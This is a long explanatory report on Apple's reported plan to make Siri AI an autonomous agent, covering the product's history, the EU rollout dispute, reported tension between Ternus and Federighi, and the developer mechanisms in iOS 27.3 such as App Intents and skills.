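# Apple's plan to turn Siri into an autonomous AI agent

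## Siri, Siri AI and what an AI agent does

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple introduced on the iPhone in 2011 and later extended to its other products. A user speaks or types a request, such as setting an alarm or finding a message, and Siri carries it out. In September 2026 Apple released a rebuilt version, Siri AI, which can hold a conversation, search the user's mail, messages and photos, and answer questions from the web. Two months later Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the company wants to turn Siri into an AI agent, software that works toward a goal, for days if necessary, without a new command at each step. The first functions could come in 2027. Apple has not announced a date or a feature list.

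Two executives appear repeatedly in the reporting. John Ternus, previously head of hardware engineering, succeeded Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive on 1 September 2026, the date that Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026) had given in June. Craig Federighi, senior vice president of Software Engineering, runs the teams that make Apple's operating systems.

### One refund, two ways of asking

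Suppose a shopper has returned a pair of boots and asks Siri whether the $120 refund has come through. Siri AI is meant for this sort of request. The press release that introduced it gives the example of finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email (Apple, 2026). Siri AI would search the shopper's mail, find the shop's last message and answer that the boots arrived on Tuesday and that the shop promises payment within ten days. It would then do nothing more until the shopper asked again, so the shopper has to remember the deadline and decide what to do if the money doesn't come.

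Now suppose the shopper tells Siri to pursue the refund until the shop has paid. This calls for an AI agent, an AI system that takes a goal from its user, chooses its own steps, acts through software and continues without a new command for each step. The German Apple news site MacTechNews makes a similar distinction in *Siri-Zukunft* (2026), its account of Gurman's report. It says Siri currently reacts to requests, whereas an agent could follow longer-term goals, decide the next step itself and continue unprompted. A standing task is a job that an agent keeps working on over hours or days.

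The work goes round in a loop:

1. The agent fixes the goal in a form it can test. Here that is $120 from the shop in the shopper's account.
2. It makes a plan: find the order number and the return receipt, note the promised date, write to the shop if the date passes.
3. It acts on the first item, through an app, a website or a message.
4. It checks the result against the goal.
5. It picks the next step, which may be to carry on, change the plan, wait, ask the shopper or stop.

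The agent then goes back to acting and checking. On the eleventh day there is no payment, so it writes to the shop, which replies that it needs proof of postage. The plan didn't cover this, so the agent revises it, then finds and sends a photo of the postal receipt. The shop answers that it has processed the refund. A program that only worked down a list would stop here, because every item is done. The agent checks the account, finds no money and checks again two days later. When the $120 arrives, it tells the shopper and ends the task.

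Most of the difficulty is in the checking and in the gaps between rounds. The agent has to remember on Thursday what it did on Monday, and something has to restart it when nobody has spoken to it. It needs access to the user's mail and photos, and some view of the account. It also needs a rule for when to check with the user. For example, if the shop offers a $130 voucher instead of the money, an agent that accepts has closed the case but may have done the opposite of what the user wanted.

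Some writers use the word "agentic" more loosely than this. In *Apple's New Siri With ChatGPT-Like Features Could Be Coming Soon*, Curry (2026) counted sending an email or ordering food on a user's behalf as agentic. Sending a single email on command would not make Siri an agent in the sense above, because Siri would do nothing further until the user spoke again.

Apple already has pieces of the loop in separate features, which it described in a second press release of June 2026. With Notify Me, the Safari browser watches a web page for a restocked product or a lower price and alerts the user. It persists but leaves the user to act. The Shortcuts app can turn a plain description into an automation, such as one that sets each morning's alarm by the first event in the calendar. The automation persists and acts, but it only follows steps set in advance, so a shortcut could look for the shop's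 email every morning but couldn't handle the request for proof of postage. The Passwords app comes closest to an agent because, after one tap, it finds its way through a website, signs in and replaces a weak password. Apple says it does this "agentically", but the job is narrow and ends once the new password is in place. The agent that Gurman reported would have to persist, act and choose its own steps, including for goals that Apple's engineers did not foresee.

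Siri AI can also act inside apps. The iOS 27.3 update, in beta testing in November 2026, widens the range of actions that apps can offer it. More actions let an agent do more, but they do not by themselves supply the loop.

### From the 2024 promise to the September 2026 release

Apple first promised a more personal Siri in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developers' conference. The assistant was meant to draw on the user's own information, understand what was on the screen and act in apps. It was part of Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, and Apple released other parts in stages over the following months. At the end of March 2025, the iOS 18.4 update extended Apple Intelligence to languages other than English and to iPhones and iPads in the European Union. A few days later, The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* (2025) reported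 that the rebuilt Siri had "yet to make an appearance". By then, Apple had been using Apple Intelligence to sell phones for more than half a year. The Australian Computer Society's *Apple debuts profoundly more capable Siri AI* later described the delays as a time of "rare turbulence" for the company and of frustration for its customers.

The plan changed over time. In January 2026 Gurman reported that Apple was building its first chatbot, code-named Campos, to replace the existing Siri interface in iOS 27. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly replacing Siri interface with actual chatbot experience for iOS 27*, users would still open it by voice or with the side button, but would then converse with it in speech or text as people do with ChatGPT. It would search the web, generate images, analyze uploaded files and work inside Apple's core apps. Apple had previously dismissed the idea of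 a "bolt-on chatbot on the side" in public. By March the reported plan also included a separate Siri app with chat bubbles and saved conversations, and Curry noted that Apple had earlier opposed a dedicated AI app.

Apple presented Siri AI at WWDC on 8 June 2026. Apple's newsroom gives the release date as 14 September, a little over two years after the original promise. Gurman's January report was right about the occasion, the month and the conversational form. 9to5Mac had also expected an interim Siri in the spring, with the old interface and Google's models, but iOS 26.4 came out with the larger overhaul still on hold. Gurman's sources had a good view of what Apple was building, but the reported dates for Siri have been less reliable, which is a fair guide to how far to trust reports about 2027.

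Assessments of Siri AI depended on what it was compared with. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* found that Apple had delivered the 2024 features and added enough to make Siri "a viable competitor" to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) compared it with rivals' newer work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had moved on from chatbots to agents that write code, use apps and handle office work, so Apple was still behind. Apple's reported plan for 2027 is meant to close the gap with those agents.

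### The models behind Siri AI

Siri AI runs on a family of models called Apple Foundation Models, some on the user's device and others on servers. Apple describes the current generation as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Apple does not specify in its June releases how the two companies divided the work, so the extent of Google's part is open to interpretation. A European Commission spokesman has called Siri AI "powered by Google", while according to *Apple* (2026), from the German technology site mobiFlip, it has a foundation comparable to Gemini's but is not Gemini with a Siri look.

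Apple is more definite about where the models run. Requests that leave the device go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI processing. Apple promises that this system does not store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. On the device, a component called the system orchestrator connects Siri AI to the Spotlight index, Apple's search index of the user's content, and to the App Toolbox, which Apple does not define. Both work entirely on the device, so in the refund example the search for the shop's email would take place on the phone. The model that writes the answer might run there or on a server. Apple does not say in the June releases how it decides which requests go where.

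If the servers keep nothing after handling a request, an agent would have to store its notes on a two-week refund case elsewhere, presumably on the device or in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, which already syncs Siri conversation history. The agent's use of server models is another constraint. In September, 9to5Mac reported Apple's confirmation that some Apple Intelligence features, including image generation, have daily limits because they depend on large server models, and that most paid iCloud+ plans raise those limits. An agent that checks and replans for two weeks would use the models many more times than a single status question does, and Apple has not said how it would ration that use.

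iOS 27 installs on phones as old as the iPhone 11 of 2019, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a newer model. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, the Vision Pro headset and recent Apple Watches with a compatible iPhone nearby. Among the phones on sale in June, only the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models could run Apple's most powerful on-device model, which adds more expressive voices and more accurate dictation.

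### Languages and countries

Siri AI launched in English only, with the label "beta", as Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* had reported before the release. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October with the 27.2 updates, as it had announced in a notice quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Siri AI Adds Languages*. In the same notice, Apple promised Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year, and these four were still to come going into December. German is on neither list, although the rest of Apple Intelligence supports it. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI*, pointed out the omission to German readers the day after the update. Siri AI still had the beta label in early November, and according to mobiFlip, Apple had not said when it would remove it.

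Apple said in June that neither Siri AI nor the other new Apple Intelligence features would be available in mainland China while it worked through regulatory requirements. The promised support for Traditional Chinese is a language setting and does not change where the features are available.

In the European Union, Siri AI works in the supported languages on the Mac and the Vision Pro, but not on the iPhone, the iPad or the Apple Watch. Apple's two releases of 8 June contradicted each other about the watch, and the October notice confirmed that it is excluded. The watch needs a nearby iPhone to run Siri AI, which probably explains the exclusion.

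Apple blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. In its June statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, the company said regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, replied the next day through its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said that the decision was Apple's alone and that nothing in the law stops the company from launching new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Associated Press).

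Both sides agree that Apple asked for 18 months and that the Commission refused. Apple describes the 18 months as a gradual rollout of a technical solution, without which any virtual assistant would get direct access to user data and lack essential protections. Regnier described them as an exemption, during which other AI agents would not have the same chance as Siri AI of being chosen by iPhone users. So the law allows Apple to launch Siri AI, but only on a condition that Apple says it cannot meet safely.

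Talks since then have been cordial but have made little progress. Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) compared Apple's version with a question-and-answer page from the Commission that gave a rather different account. In early October, *Apple-KI* (Heute, 2026) described the negotiations as stalled. In a notice later that month, Apple said it was working "constructively" with the EU to find a way forward.

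The most hopeful sign is a secondhand remark in mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026). The podcaster Malte Kirchner gathered at an Apple event that the mood was more optimistic than the official wording suggests. Apple has given no date for a European launch. mobiFlip forecasts one with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027, but this is a guess based on how Apple Intelligence reached Europe in 2025.

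The same site also raises the question of whether iPhones in the EU would get the new Siri functions Apple shows with iOS 28 in June 2027. An agent makes that question harder because it would need deeper access to mail, accounts and apps to pursue a refund than to answer a status question. Under the Commission's reading of the law, Apple would have to offer competing agents that access on equal terms.

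## What Ternus reportedly asked of Federighi, and what he says in public

Gurman's main story in the 8 November 2026 issue of Power On, his Bloomberg newsletter, was that Ternus had pressed Federighi at a private meeting to move faster on AI. Six days before the report, Ternus took questions about Siri and AI agents on Apple's quarterly call with financial analysts. He spoke well of agents, stressed security and gave no dates.

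### The meeting

Other outlets summarized the newsletter over the next two days. The fullest summary was *Bericht* (Rechsteiner, 2026), on the Swiss site macprime. Rechsteiner writes that Ternus told Federighi in a confidential meeting that Apple had to "accelerate" its software roadmap and quickly get beyond the bare minimum of improvements to Siri. Ternus was frustrated because he thought Apple was treating AI less urgently than its competitors were. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Satisfied With Siri's AI Progress* (Quintet, 2026) links his frustration to rivals' new assistants, which can work independently.

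Neither writer gives a date for the meeting, though Quintet says it took place "recently". Ternus became chief executive on 1 September, so it was probably within his first ten weeks in the job. It may have come before or after the analyst call.

The accounts differ slightly on what Ternus wanted Siri to move beyond. Rechsteiner describes improvements that Apple was more or less obliged to make. Montoro (2026), in *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia*, describes basic improvements that Siri has already received, which would mean Ternus wanted to go beyond Siri AI itself. Both are probably translating the same English phrase, so the difference matters little, but it leaves unclear whether Ternus was complaining about the September release or about plans for the next one.

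It is unclear whether Ternus asked for an agent at all. Chawake (2026) suggests he did in the headline, *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, and Montoro's headline is similar. Rechsteiner reports the request to speed up, then lists the plans for a more agentic Siri as a separate item in the same newsletter. Quintet attributes the agent plans to sources, not to anything Ternus said in the room. Ternus may well have had an agent in mind, given what reportedly bothered him about competitors, but the fuller accounts describe a broader and vaguer request to go faster and aim higher. Kolacz (2026), in *Ternus chce szybszych aktualizacji oprogramowania*, relates the pressure to Apple's operating systems in general.

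The request fits what other reports say about Ternus's first months. In late September, Hardy (2026) wrote in *John Ternus plans to accelerate Apple product launches* that the new chief executive reportedly wanted to develop products faster, launch devices more often and run a leaner organization. If he wants that from the hardware teams he used to lead, he presumably wants something similar from software.

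### How Gurman's sources portray Federighi

Federighi has been responsible for Apple's AI work as well as its operating systems since John Giannandrea, the previous head of AI, left at the end of 2025. Rechsteiner's summary of the newsletter portrays Federighi as an AI skeptic who worries about privacy, security, and AI's effects on society and the job market.

The newsletter also criticizes how far ahead Federighi plans. According to Rechsteiner, he looks 12 to 18 months ahead, whereas Apple's hardware divisions plan several years ahead. Eighteen months from November 2026 is about May 2028, which is after iOS 28 should come out in September 2027 but before the next major version. Ternus spent his career in hardware, where a chip or a new kind of device takes years to prepare, so planning only one major release ahead may seem short to him.

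Planning a year at a time is less obviously a fault in AI. A plan drawn up three years ago would have predated the consumer agents Apple now has to compete with, and Apple would have had to rewrite it several times. But some of what an agent needs takes longer than one release. Apple has to persuade outside developers to open their apps to Siri and build a memory that can keep track of a refund case for two weeks. If Federighi plans this work a year at a time, Apple may find in 2027 that it should have started in 2025.

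Federighi's management style has also drawn criticism. Schock (2026), in *Ternus soll Federighi zu mehr Software-Tempo drängen*, on the German site SmartHome Kompass, describes him as deeply involved in details. Rechsteiner writes that it is hard to disagree with him because he tends to argue until the other side gives up. According to Quintet's summary, some employees believe this limits competing ideas. The people most likely to tell a reporter this are those who lost the arguments, and they would describe a stubborn manager in much the same way whether he was right or wrong. The accounts give no example of a good idea that Federighi blocked by arguing against it.

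### The case for his caution

Users would have to trust an agent more than they trust Siri AI. In the refund example, it would write to the shop in the shopper's name and look at a bank account, perhaps while the shopper is asleep. A wrong action, such as accepting the voucher, can be hard to reverse, whereas a wrong answer wastes a minute or two. Apple sells the iPhone partly on privacy, so it has more to lose from such a mistake than a company without that reputation. At WWDC in June 2026, as Rechsteiner recalls, Federighi called privacy in AI "non-negotiable". Because he said this in public as Apple's head of software, Ternus would have to disown the statement to overrule him on privacy.

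Apple's recent history also supports Federighi's position. He ran software engineering through the two years of delay after the 2024 announcement, so he has good reason to want a feature working before Apple promises it.

The new Siri finally came out under Federighi, and Quintet credits him for that despite the complaints. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026), based on a report in The Information, a technology news site, describes how he sped up the overhaul of Siri after taking direct control of the AI organization. He relied on AI models from outside Apple to move the project forward after years of internal delays and friction.

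This is hard to reconcile with the description of Federighi as slowing AI down, unless the two reports judge him by different standards. The January report compared him with Apple's earlier record, which was poor. Ternus is reportedly comparing Apple with its competitors, some of which have already released agents. Federighi could be faster than his predecessor and still too slow for Ternus.

Federighi may also disagree with Ternus about what Siri is for. At a WWDC question-and-answer session, he described it as "an integral but conversational tool that you use in the moment" (Spoonauer, 2026, *Apple insists new Siri AI isn't a chatbot*). He was explaining why Siri AI is not a separate chatbot, so he was not passing judgment on agents. Still, a tool for use in the moment is close to the opposite of software that works on a refund for two weeks while its owner does other things. If Federighi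 meant the phrase as a general description, Ternus is asking him for a different product as well as a faster schedule.

The arguments for caution are weaker on society and jobs than on privacy, because Apple does little for either by holding back its agent while Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI offer theirs. The privacy argument is also limited, because if iPhone owners get tired of waiting and give a rival's agent access to their mail and bank accounts, Apple's restraint will have protected its reputation more than their data.

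### What Ternus told the analysts

Ternus made his public remarks on 2 November 2026, in his first earnings call as chief executive. The call started at 2 p.m. in California, according to live notes by MacDailyNews (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2026 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2026) confirms the occasion and lists Siri AI among the topics. The chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, and the chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, joined Ternus on the call.

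*Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026, Fortune) has the best account of what Ternus said about agents. When an analyst asked about the industry's shift toward consumer agents such as Meta's Muse, Ternus replied that Siri is "primarily request-based today", but that its architecture would allow Apple to expand its capabilities substantially over time. He called agentic capabilities "promising tools for users", but he stressed security and privacy and warned that people need to understand exactly what they are giving an agent access to. When analysts asked about the roadmap for Siri AI, he and Parekh offered few details.

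*Ternus Privately Drives Siri Agent Push* (Prior, 2026), published in the Foreign Policy Journal, reports that Ternus described Siri as having a "modern orchestrator-driven architecture". The journal is a less established source on Apple than Fortune, but the phrase fits the system orchestrator that Apple described in June. It also explains the point about expansion, because if one component passes each request to the right tool, engineers can give Siri a new ability by adding a tool, without rebuilding the assistant. New tools alone would still leave Siri what Ternus calls "request-based".

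A day later, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) gave a stricter version, in which Ternus said that Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once it can be sure that users truly understand the risks. This paraphrase is so close to Herrera's account that both almost certainly describe the same answer on the same call. 3 November is the date of the article.

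The two versions would commit Apple to different things. If users must know what access they grant, Apple could meet the requirement with clear permission screens, built in time for any release. Requiring Apple to be sure first that users understand the risks could delay an agent indefinitely, because companies can rarely be sure of that. Herrera's version is safer to rely on because it includes some of Ternus's words.

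Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, was not satisfied with the answer and wrote on X, "It's clear they don't want to talk about personalized agents." Dave Lee, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, thought Ternus had kept to a script and left too many questions to Parekh and Khan, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus criticized for delivering scripted first earnings call* (2026). MacDailyNews disagreed and pointed out that Apple's earlier calls had been just as scripted. Such scripting makes the call a poor guide to what Ternus thinks privately.

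### Do the two positions conflict?

Prior contrasts the "internal urgency" of Ternus's reported request with his "composed public posture", and writes that Ternus suggested Siri would expand gradually. The tone does differ, but the phrase in Herrera's account, "over time", doesn't commit Apple to any particular speed. Neither writer reports that Ternus told analysts Apple was moving fast enough, which would have contradicted what he reportedly told Federighi.

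A chief executive can demand speed from his staff without promising investors anything, and after 2024 a public promise from Ternus would have been reckless. If he had announced an agent for 2027 and Federighi's teams had missed the date, Apple would have repeated its worst mistake with Siri in his first year as chief executive. He had also shown restraint earlier in 2026, in an interview he gave with Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, which left 9to5Mac hopeful that he would not fall into an "AI everything" trap.

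In public, Ternus talks about privacy and security in rather the same way as Federighi does in the newsletter's account. Both want users protected before an agent gets access to their accounts. They could still disagree about how much protection is enough, and about whether to release a limited agent early or wait for a better one. Those disagreements would become serious only if an agent were nearly ready but not yet safe enough for Federighi.

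Cost may also slow the work. Herrera reports that Apple expects its gross margin to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46% in the December quarter, mostly because of memory prices but partly because of the cost of ramping up Siri AI. An agent that runs for days would add to that cost, so if Ternus wants one soon, he will have to fund it as well as persuade Federighi.

### How far to trust the report

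The only evidence for the meeting is Gurman's report, though the story appeared in English, German, Spanish and Polish within three days. Quintet, Rechsteiner and Schock all credit Gurman, and none of them adds another source. Schock's article is further removed, because it credits 9to5Mac with finding the story in the newsletter.

Gurman's record gives his report some credibility. Fortune (2025) said he had "reported accurately on Apple for years" thanks to sources deep inside the company. In October 2025 he named Ternus as the leading internal candidate to succeed Cook, as MacRumors' *Gurman* (2025) recorded, and Ternus took over eleven months later. He has also been right about the form of Siri AI, though less accurate about its timing. So he evidently has sources who know what Apple's leaders are doing. But nobody outside Apple can check his account of a private conversation between two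 executives the way they could check his forecast about Ternus.

Quintet describes the sources as "people familiar with the situation". That could mean someone in the room, someone Ternus or Federighi told, or someone who heard it third-hand. Their motives are also unknown. People close to Ternus might want investors to know that he is impatient, particularly in the week after a call that some investors found dull, and people in the software teams might want a different boss.

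The most believable parts of the story are that Ternus, as a new chief executive, met his software chief about AI and asked for faster work. It is harder for a source to know that Ternus was frustrated, unless he expressed it. The description of Federighi's character is the least certain part, because it depends on who was asked.

In January, The Information reported on how Federighi took over AI. That reporting, which Siegler's *Apple's Twin Suns* credits to Aaron Tilley and Wayne Ma, is independent of Gurman's. It supports the newsletter's account of Federighi's authority over AI, but not its account of the meeting, which had not yet happened.

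AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) was more skeptical of the newsletter than most coverage. It noted that Apple had seemingly kept to the AI strategy Giannandrea set nearly a decade earlier, regardless of any internal battles. That is hard to accept in full, since Siri AI uses Google's models. The skepticism is still useful because executives can argue for years without changing a company's strategy.

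Apple had not commented when Schock wrote on the day of the newsletter, and Rechsteiner, writing two days later, mentions no response. We can infer little from that silence about a private meeting, either way. iOS 27.3 won't settle the matter either, since it was already in beta testing when the newsletter came out and Apple's engineers had probably planned most of it before Ternus took office. iOS 28 is the first release in which faster work could plausibly show.

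## What Siri AI can do inside apps in iOS 27.3

Apple released the first beta of iOS 27.3 to developers on 3 November 2026, five days before Gurman's newsletter. In this beta, users can ask Siri AI what it can do in Apple's own apps and then have it do the task (Rechsteiner, *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden*, 2026).

On the same day, Apple began letting any developer connect an app to Siri AI. When Siri AI was released in September, it could act only in the kinds of app Apple had chosen. Apple calls the wider access the Siri AI Developer Preview, and it also works in the 27.3 betas for the iPad, the Mac and the Vision Pro. According to *Siri-Zukunft*, the two changes lay the foundation for the agent.

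### Actions in Apple's own apps

*Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) quotes Apple's list of the 15 apps that are getting the new abilities: Safari, Mail, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Notes, Journal, Finder, Files, Preview, Photos, Music, Maps, Weather and Shortcuts. One of Apple's two sample requests, to find a coffee shop the user visited last week, only requires Siri AI to look something up. The other, to archive files the user hasn't opened in over a year, could change hundreds of files at once, so the user has to trust that Siri AI picked the right ones and that "archive" means what the user thinks it means.

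In the beta itself, Viticci found three sets of instructions that Apple wrote for Siri AI. One explains how to select and edit text in Notes. He also describes instructions for managing files.

In *Siri AI keeps on improving* (Six Colors, 2026), Jason Snell calls the Siri features that the betas add to Safari "major". The second beta, in mid-November, also gave Siri AI an entire web page as context, according to Levytam's *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (2026). Presumably a user can now ask about the end of a long article while still reading the beginning.

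The second beta also lets Siri AI use Health data. Health was not on Apple's 3 November list, although the first beta included a redesigned Health app with a feature named Healthy Age (Edwards, 2026, *Apple releases iOS 27.3 beta 1 with major new features*). So Apple was still expanding what Siri AI can access during testing, and the finished update may differ from both betas.

Apple's two examples don't clearly involve Photos or most of the other apps on the list. A user would have to ask Siri AI what it can do in those apps, which may be why Apple added the ability to ask. A voice assistant has no menus, so people tend to stick to the few commands they already know.

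### How an app offers an action

Siri AI works inside apps through App Intents, the framework with which an app declares actions that Siri and the system can call directly. Suppose the shopper who is waiting for $120 has an app from the bank, and the bank wants Siri AI to be able to look for a payment. Its developers would write three things:

- An app intent, which is a piece of code for one action. They might name it Find Payment.
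- The intent's parameters, which are the details it needs. Here they could be an amount, a sender and a range of dates.
- An app entity, which is a type of object that the app's actions work on. In this case the entity is a payment, and each payment has its own identifier so that a later action can refer to the same one.

When Siri AI calls Find Payment with $120, the name of the shop and the past two weeks, the bank's code finds and returns any matching payments. Siri AI doesn't have to open the app and look for the right button, as it would with computer use.

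In the Apple Intelligence Group Lab, a question session for developers that Apple (2026) recorded in June, Apple's engineers explained how Siri AI picks an action. A large language model works out what the user wants from the request and chooses among the available actions. Older versions of Siri needed commands in a more or less fixed form. Now the shopper can ask "Did the boots money turn up?" and the model has to connect that with Find Payment.

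The question contains none of the three parameters, so Siri AI has to find them elsewhere. The shop's last email, which is in the Spotlight index, contains the shop's name, the amount and the return date. The return date provides a sensible range to search. If two orders fit, Siri AI can ask which one the shopper means.

Siri AI can get some details from the screen. Developers can label what their app is displaying, and one of Apple's sessions shows them how to connect that content to actions Siri can perform. In *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, Tsai (2026) quotes Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, who gives an example from the new preview. If a ride-sharing app is showing the progress of a trip and the user says "change the ride address", Siri AI infers which app the user means without the user having to name it.

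### Why the bank was left out until November

At the time of the June session, the bank's developers could have used App Intents to make Find Payment available in the Shortcuts app and Spotlight, but not in Siri AI, which worked only with actions that followed an app schema. A schema is a template that Apple designs for a common type of action, such as creating a calendar event, and tunes its models to handle. One developer in the session pointed out that there was no schema for finance. Another had a time-tracking app that fell between a timer and a calendar and fitted neither.

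The engineers suggested some workarounds. An app could use a general search schema, so that a request to order a bicycle would open the shop's app at the search results and the user would finish the order by hand. Or it could offer an App Shortcut, which requires a set phrase. Neither would have let Siri AI look for the $120 in response to a loosely worded question.

Templates let Apple test its models on a known set of actions before anyone relies on them, but many apps didn't fit the templates. Jordan Morgan, an iOS developer whom Tsai also quotes, complained that developers "had to squeeze our apps into boxes Apple picked". Apple dropped that restriction in 27.3, so Siri AI can call any custom action. The bank can declare Find Payment without fitting it to a template, if its developers update their older App Intents code.

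Apple now has less control over quality. If a developer describes an action badly, or declares two that sound alike, the model may select the wrong one. Apple's new documentation includes advice on evaluating an app's behavior with Siri AI, so Apple evidently expects developers to do some of the testing that templates made unnecessary.

### When Siri AI has to ask first

Developers can require user confirmation for an action, either every time or only under conditions they set. Apple's *App Intents updates* (2026) describes a further safeguard for shared or public items. If an app specifies who owns an item, the system can request confirmation before a destructive or sensitive action. For example, it might delete a private note immediately but request confirmation before deleting one that ten colleagues use.

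Apple also lets developers make an action reversible and have the app clean up if a user cancels halfway. If an action fails, the app can report that it lacks a permission or that the user has to do something.

Developers choose whether to adopt each of these options. Two banks could offer the same transfer through Siri AI, and one might ask for confirmation every time while the other asks only above $500. That difference is tolerable when the user is present and has just made the request, but it would matter more if Siri were acting while the user was asleep.

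### Skills

Developers use custom actions to tell Siri AI what an app can do, but some requests need several actions in the right order. For these requests, Apple has announced skills, which are written instructions that a developer includes in an app. Apple has also published documentation for them.

A skill is a text file in Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists. In the documentation that Viticci quotes, Apple suggests that developers use it to specify the intent for each step, the order of the steps, how to tell similar items apart and "what not to do". In its skill for refunds, the bank might instruct Siri AI to search completed payments before pending ones and not to count a voucher as a payment.

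Skills depend on App Intents. If a banking app doesn't declare an action for disputing a charge, a skill that describes how to dispute one is useless because Siri AI has no action to call. An app doesn't need skills if its actions are simple enough for the model to use without them.

Viticci worked out from the beta's code how Siri AI reads skills. The component that manages the work, which Apple calls the "agentic planner" in the code, starts with a list of only each skill's name and a short description. When a skill seems to fit the request, the planner loads its full instructions and uses them for the current turn of the conversation. It can then receive a result or a follow-up question for the user. This suits a phone with dozens of apps, because a model that had to read every app's instructions before each answer would be slow and more likely to make mistakes.

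The format follows Agent Skills, an existing specification that Apple did not invent. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith noted that other companies' agents, such as Claude and Codex, could clearly use the same files. This reduces the work for developers who already write skills for those agents. In its own file-management skills, Apple explains Siri AI's tools by comparing them with bash commands, the typed instructions that programmers use to move and copy files. Language models are trained on vast numbers of these commands, so the comparison is probably an efficient way to explain a new tool.

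A developer at the June session asked why Apple used hard-coded schemas instead of letting apps describe their abilities in Markdown skills. Less than five months later, Apple offered almost exactly that. Greg Pierce, another developer in Tsai's collection, had not expected the change until the next WWDC. Apple's software teams can evidently move fast on Siri, although Ternus is reportedly frustrated with them.

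The developers' main complaint so far is minor. Anders Borum would like to offer some actions only to Siri AI, because an action that suits the Shortcuts app doesn't always suit a language model.

### One request through two apps

Apple's documentation includes the request "send my favorite sneakers to my partner", which needs both a shopping app and a messaging app. Apple summarizes how Siri AI handles it in one sentence. The table breaks that down into separate calls, with invented names for the actions and the partner.

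| Siri AI calls | What it passes in | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| The shopping app's skill for sharing products | The name of the skill | Instructions: look in the favorites, ask if several products match, do not place an order |
| Find Favorites, in the shopping app | Type of product: sneakers | One product, with an identifier, a name, a picture and a link |
| A search in Contacts | "Partner" | Alex, with a phone number |
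| Send Message, in the messaging app | Recipient: Alex. Content: the picture and the link | Word that the message has gone |

Contacts supplies a detail, but the main exchange is between the shopping and messaging apps, which never communicate directly. The system orchestrator calls the shopping app and passes part of what it returns to the messaging app. Apple's engineers said in June that only the system can access the content an app adds to the Spotlight index, so the messaging app can't use the index to look through the user's shopping.

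The apps also limit which data can pass between them. The shopping app uses a programming interface called Transferable to set which data it exports and in what form. It might export a picture and a link but not the user's delivery address. The messaging app sets which data it accepts. If it accepts only text, Alex gets the link without the picture.

The request can stall at any of these points. If the user has saved three pairs of sneakers, or Contacts doesn't record who the partner is, Siri AI has to ask. If the messaging app's developers haven't declared an action for sending, Siri AI can't finish the job this way. The last call is the only one the user can't easily undo, so it is the natural place for a confirmation.

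### Personal context and the rumored "memory graph"

To identify "my partner", Siri AI needs what Apple calls personal context understanding, much of which comes from the Spotlight index. Before 27.3, Siri AI could bring up items from other companies' apps only if they fitted one of Apple's schemas. Now it can bring up any item that an app has added to the index, such as a payment in the bank's app. Apps can also report what the user has done in them to the system, which Apple says helps make its AI features feel more personal.

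A rumored "memory graph" might go further. In computing, a graph is a set of items and the links between them, so if the name is accurate, the store would hold people, places, messages and purchases and the connections among them. In the refund case, it might record that the shop's email is about the boots and that a $120 payment would settle the return. An index helps Siri AI find the email and the payment, but the model has to work out how they are related each time the shopper asks. Saved connections would help most with a task that lasts two weeks.

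That is only an inference from the name. Apple mentions the Spotlight index but no graph in the parts of the 3 November announcement that Viticci and Tsai quote. Rechsteiner and MacTechNews don't mention a graph either in their accounts of the agent plan from Gurman's newsletter. The rumor is much weaker than the reports about app actions, which any developer with the beta can try.

### Why this is not yet an agent

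Siri AI does some of what an agent does during the few seconds the sneakers request lasts. It takes a goal, chooses the calls and makes them without a new command for each. The name "agentic planner" is fair to that extent.

But the user has to start the request, and the work ends when the message is sent. Siri AI doesn't check the next day whether Alex has replied, or send a reminder if not. Nothing in Apple's description of 27.3 suggests that it could do so even if asked.

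With iOS 27.3 and a bank whose app supports Siri AI, the shopper could ask Siri AI on the eleventh day whether the $120 refund had arrived, learn that it hadn't, and tell it to write to the shop. That would save several minutes of searching and typing, but the shopper would still have to remember the date and deal with the shop's reply.

App Intents lets a developer keep an action running longer in the background and report its progress. This suits a single continuous job, such as uploading a long video. It doesn't prompt Siri AI to check the bank account again on Thursday, or let it change the plan after reading the shop's reply.

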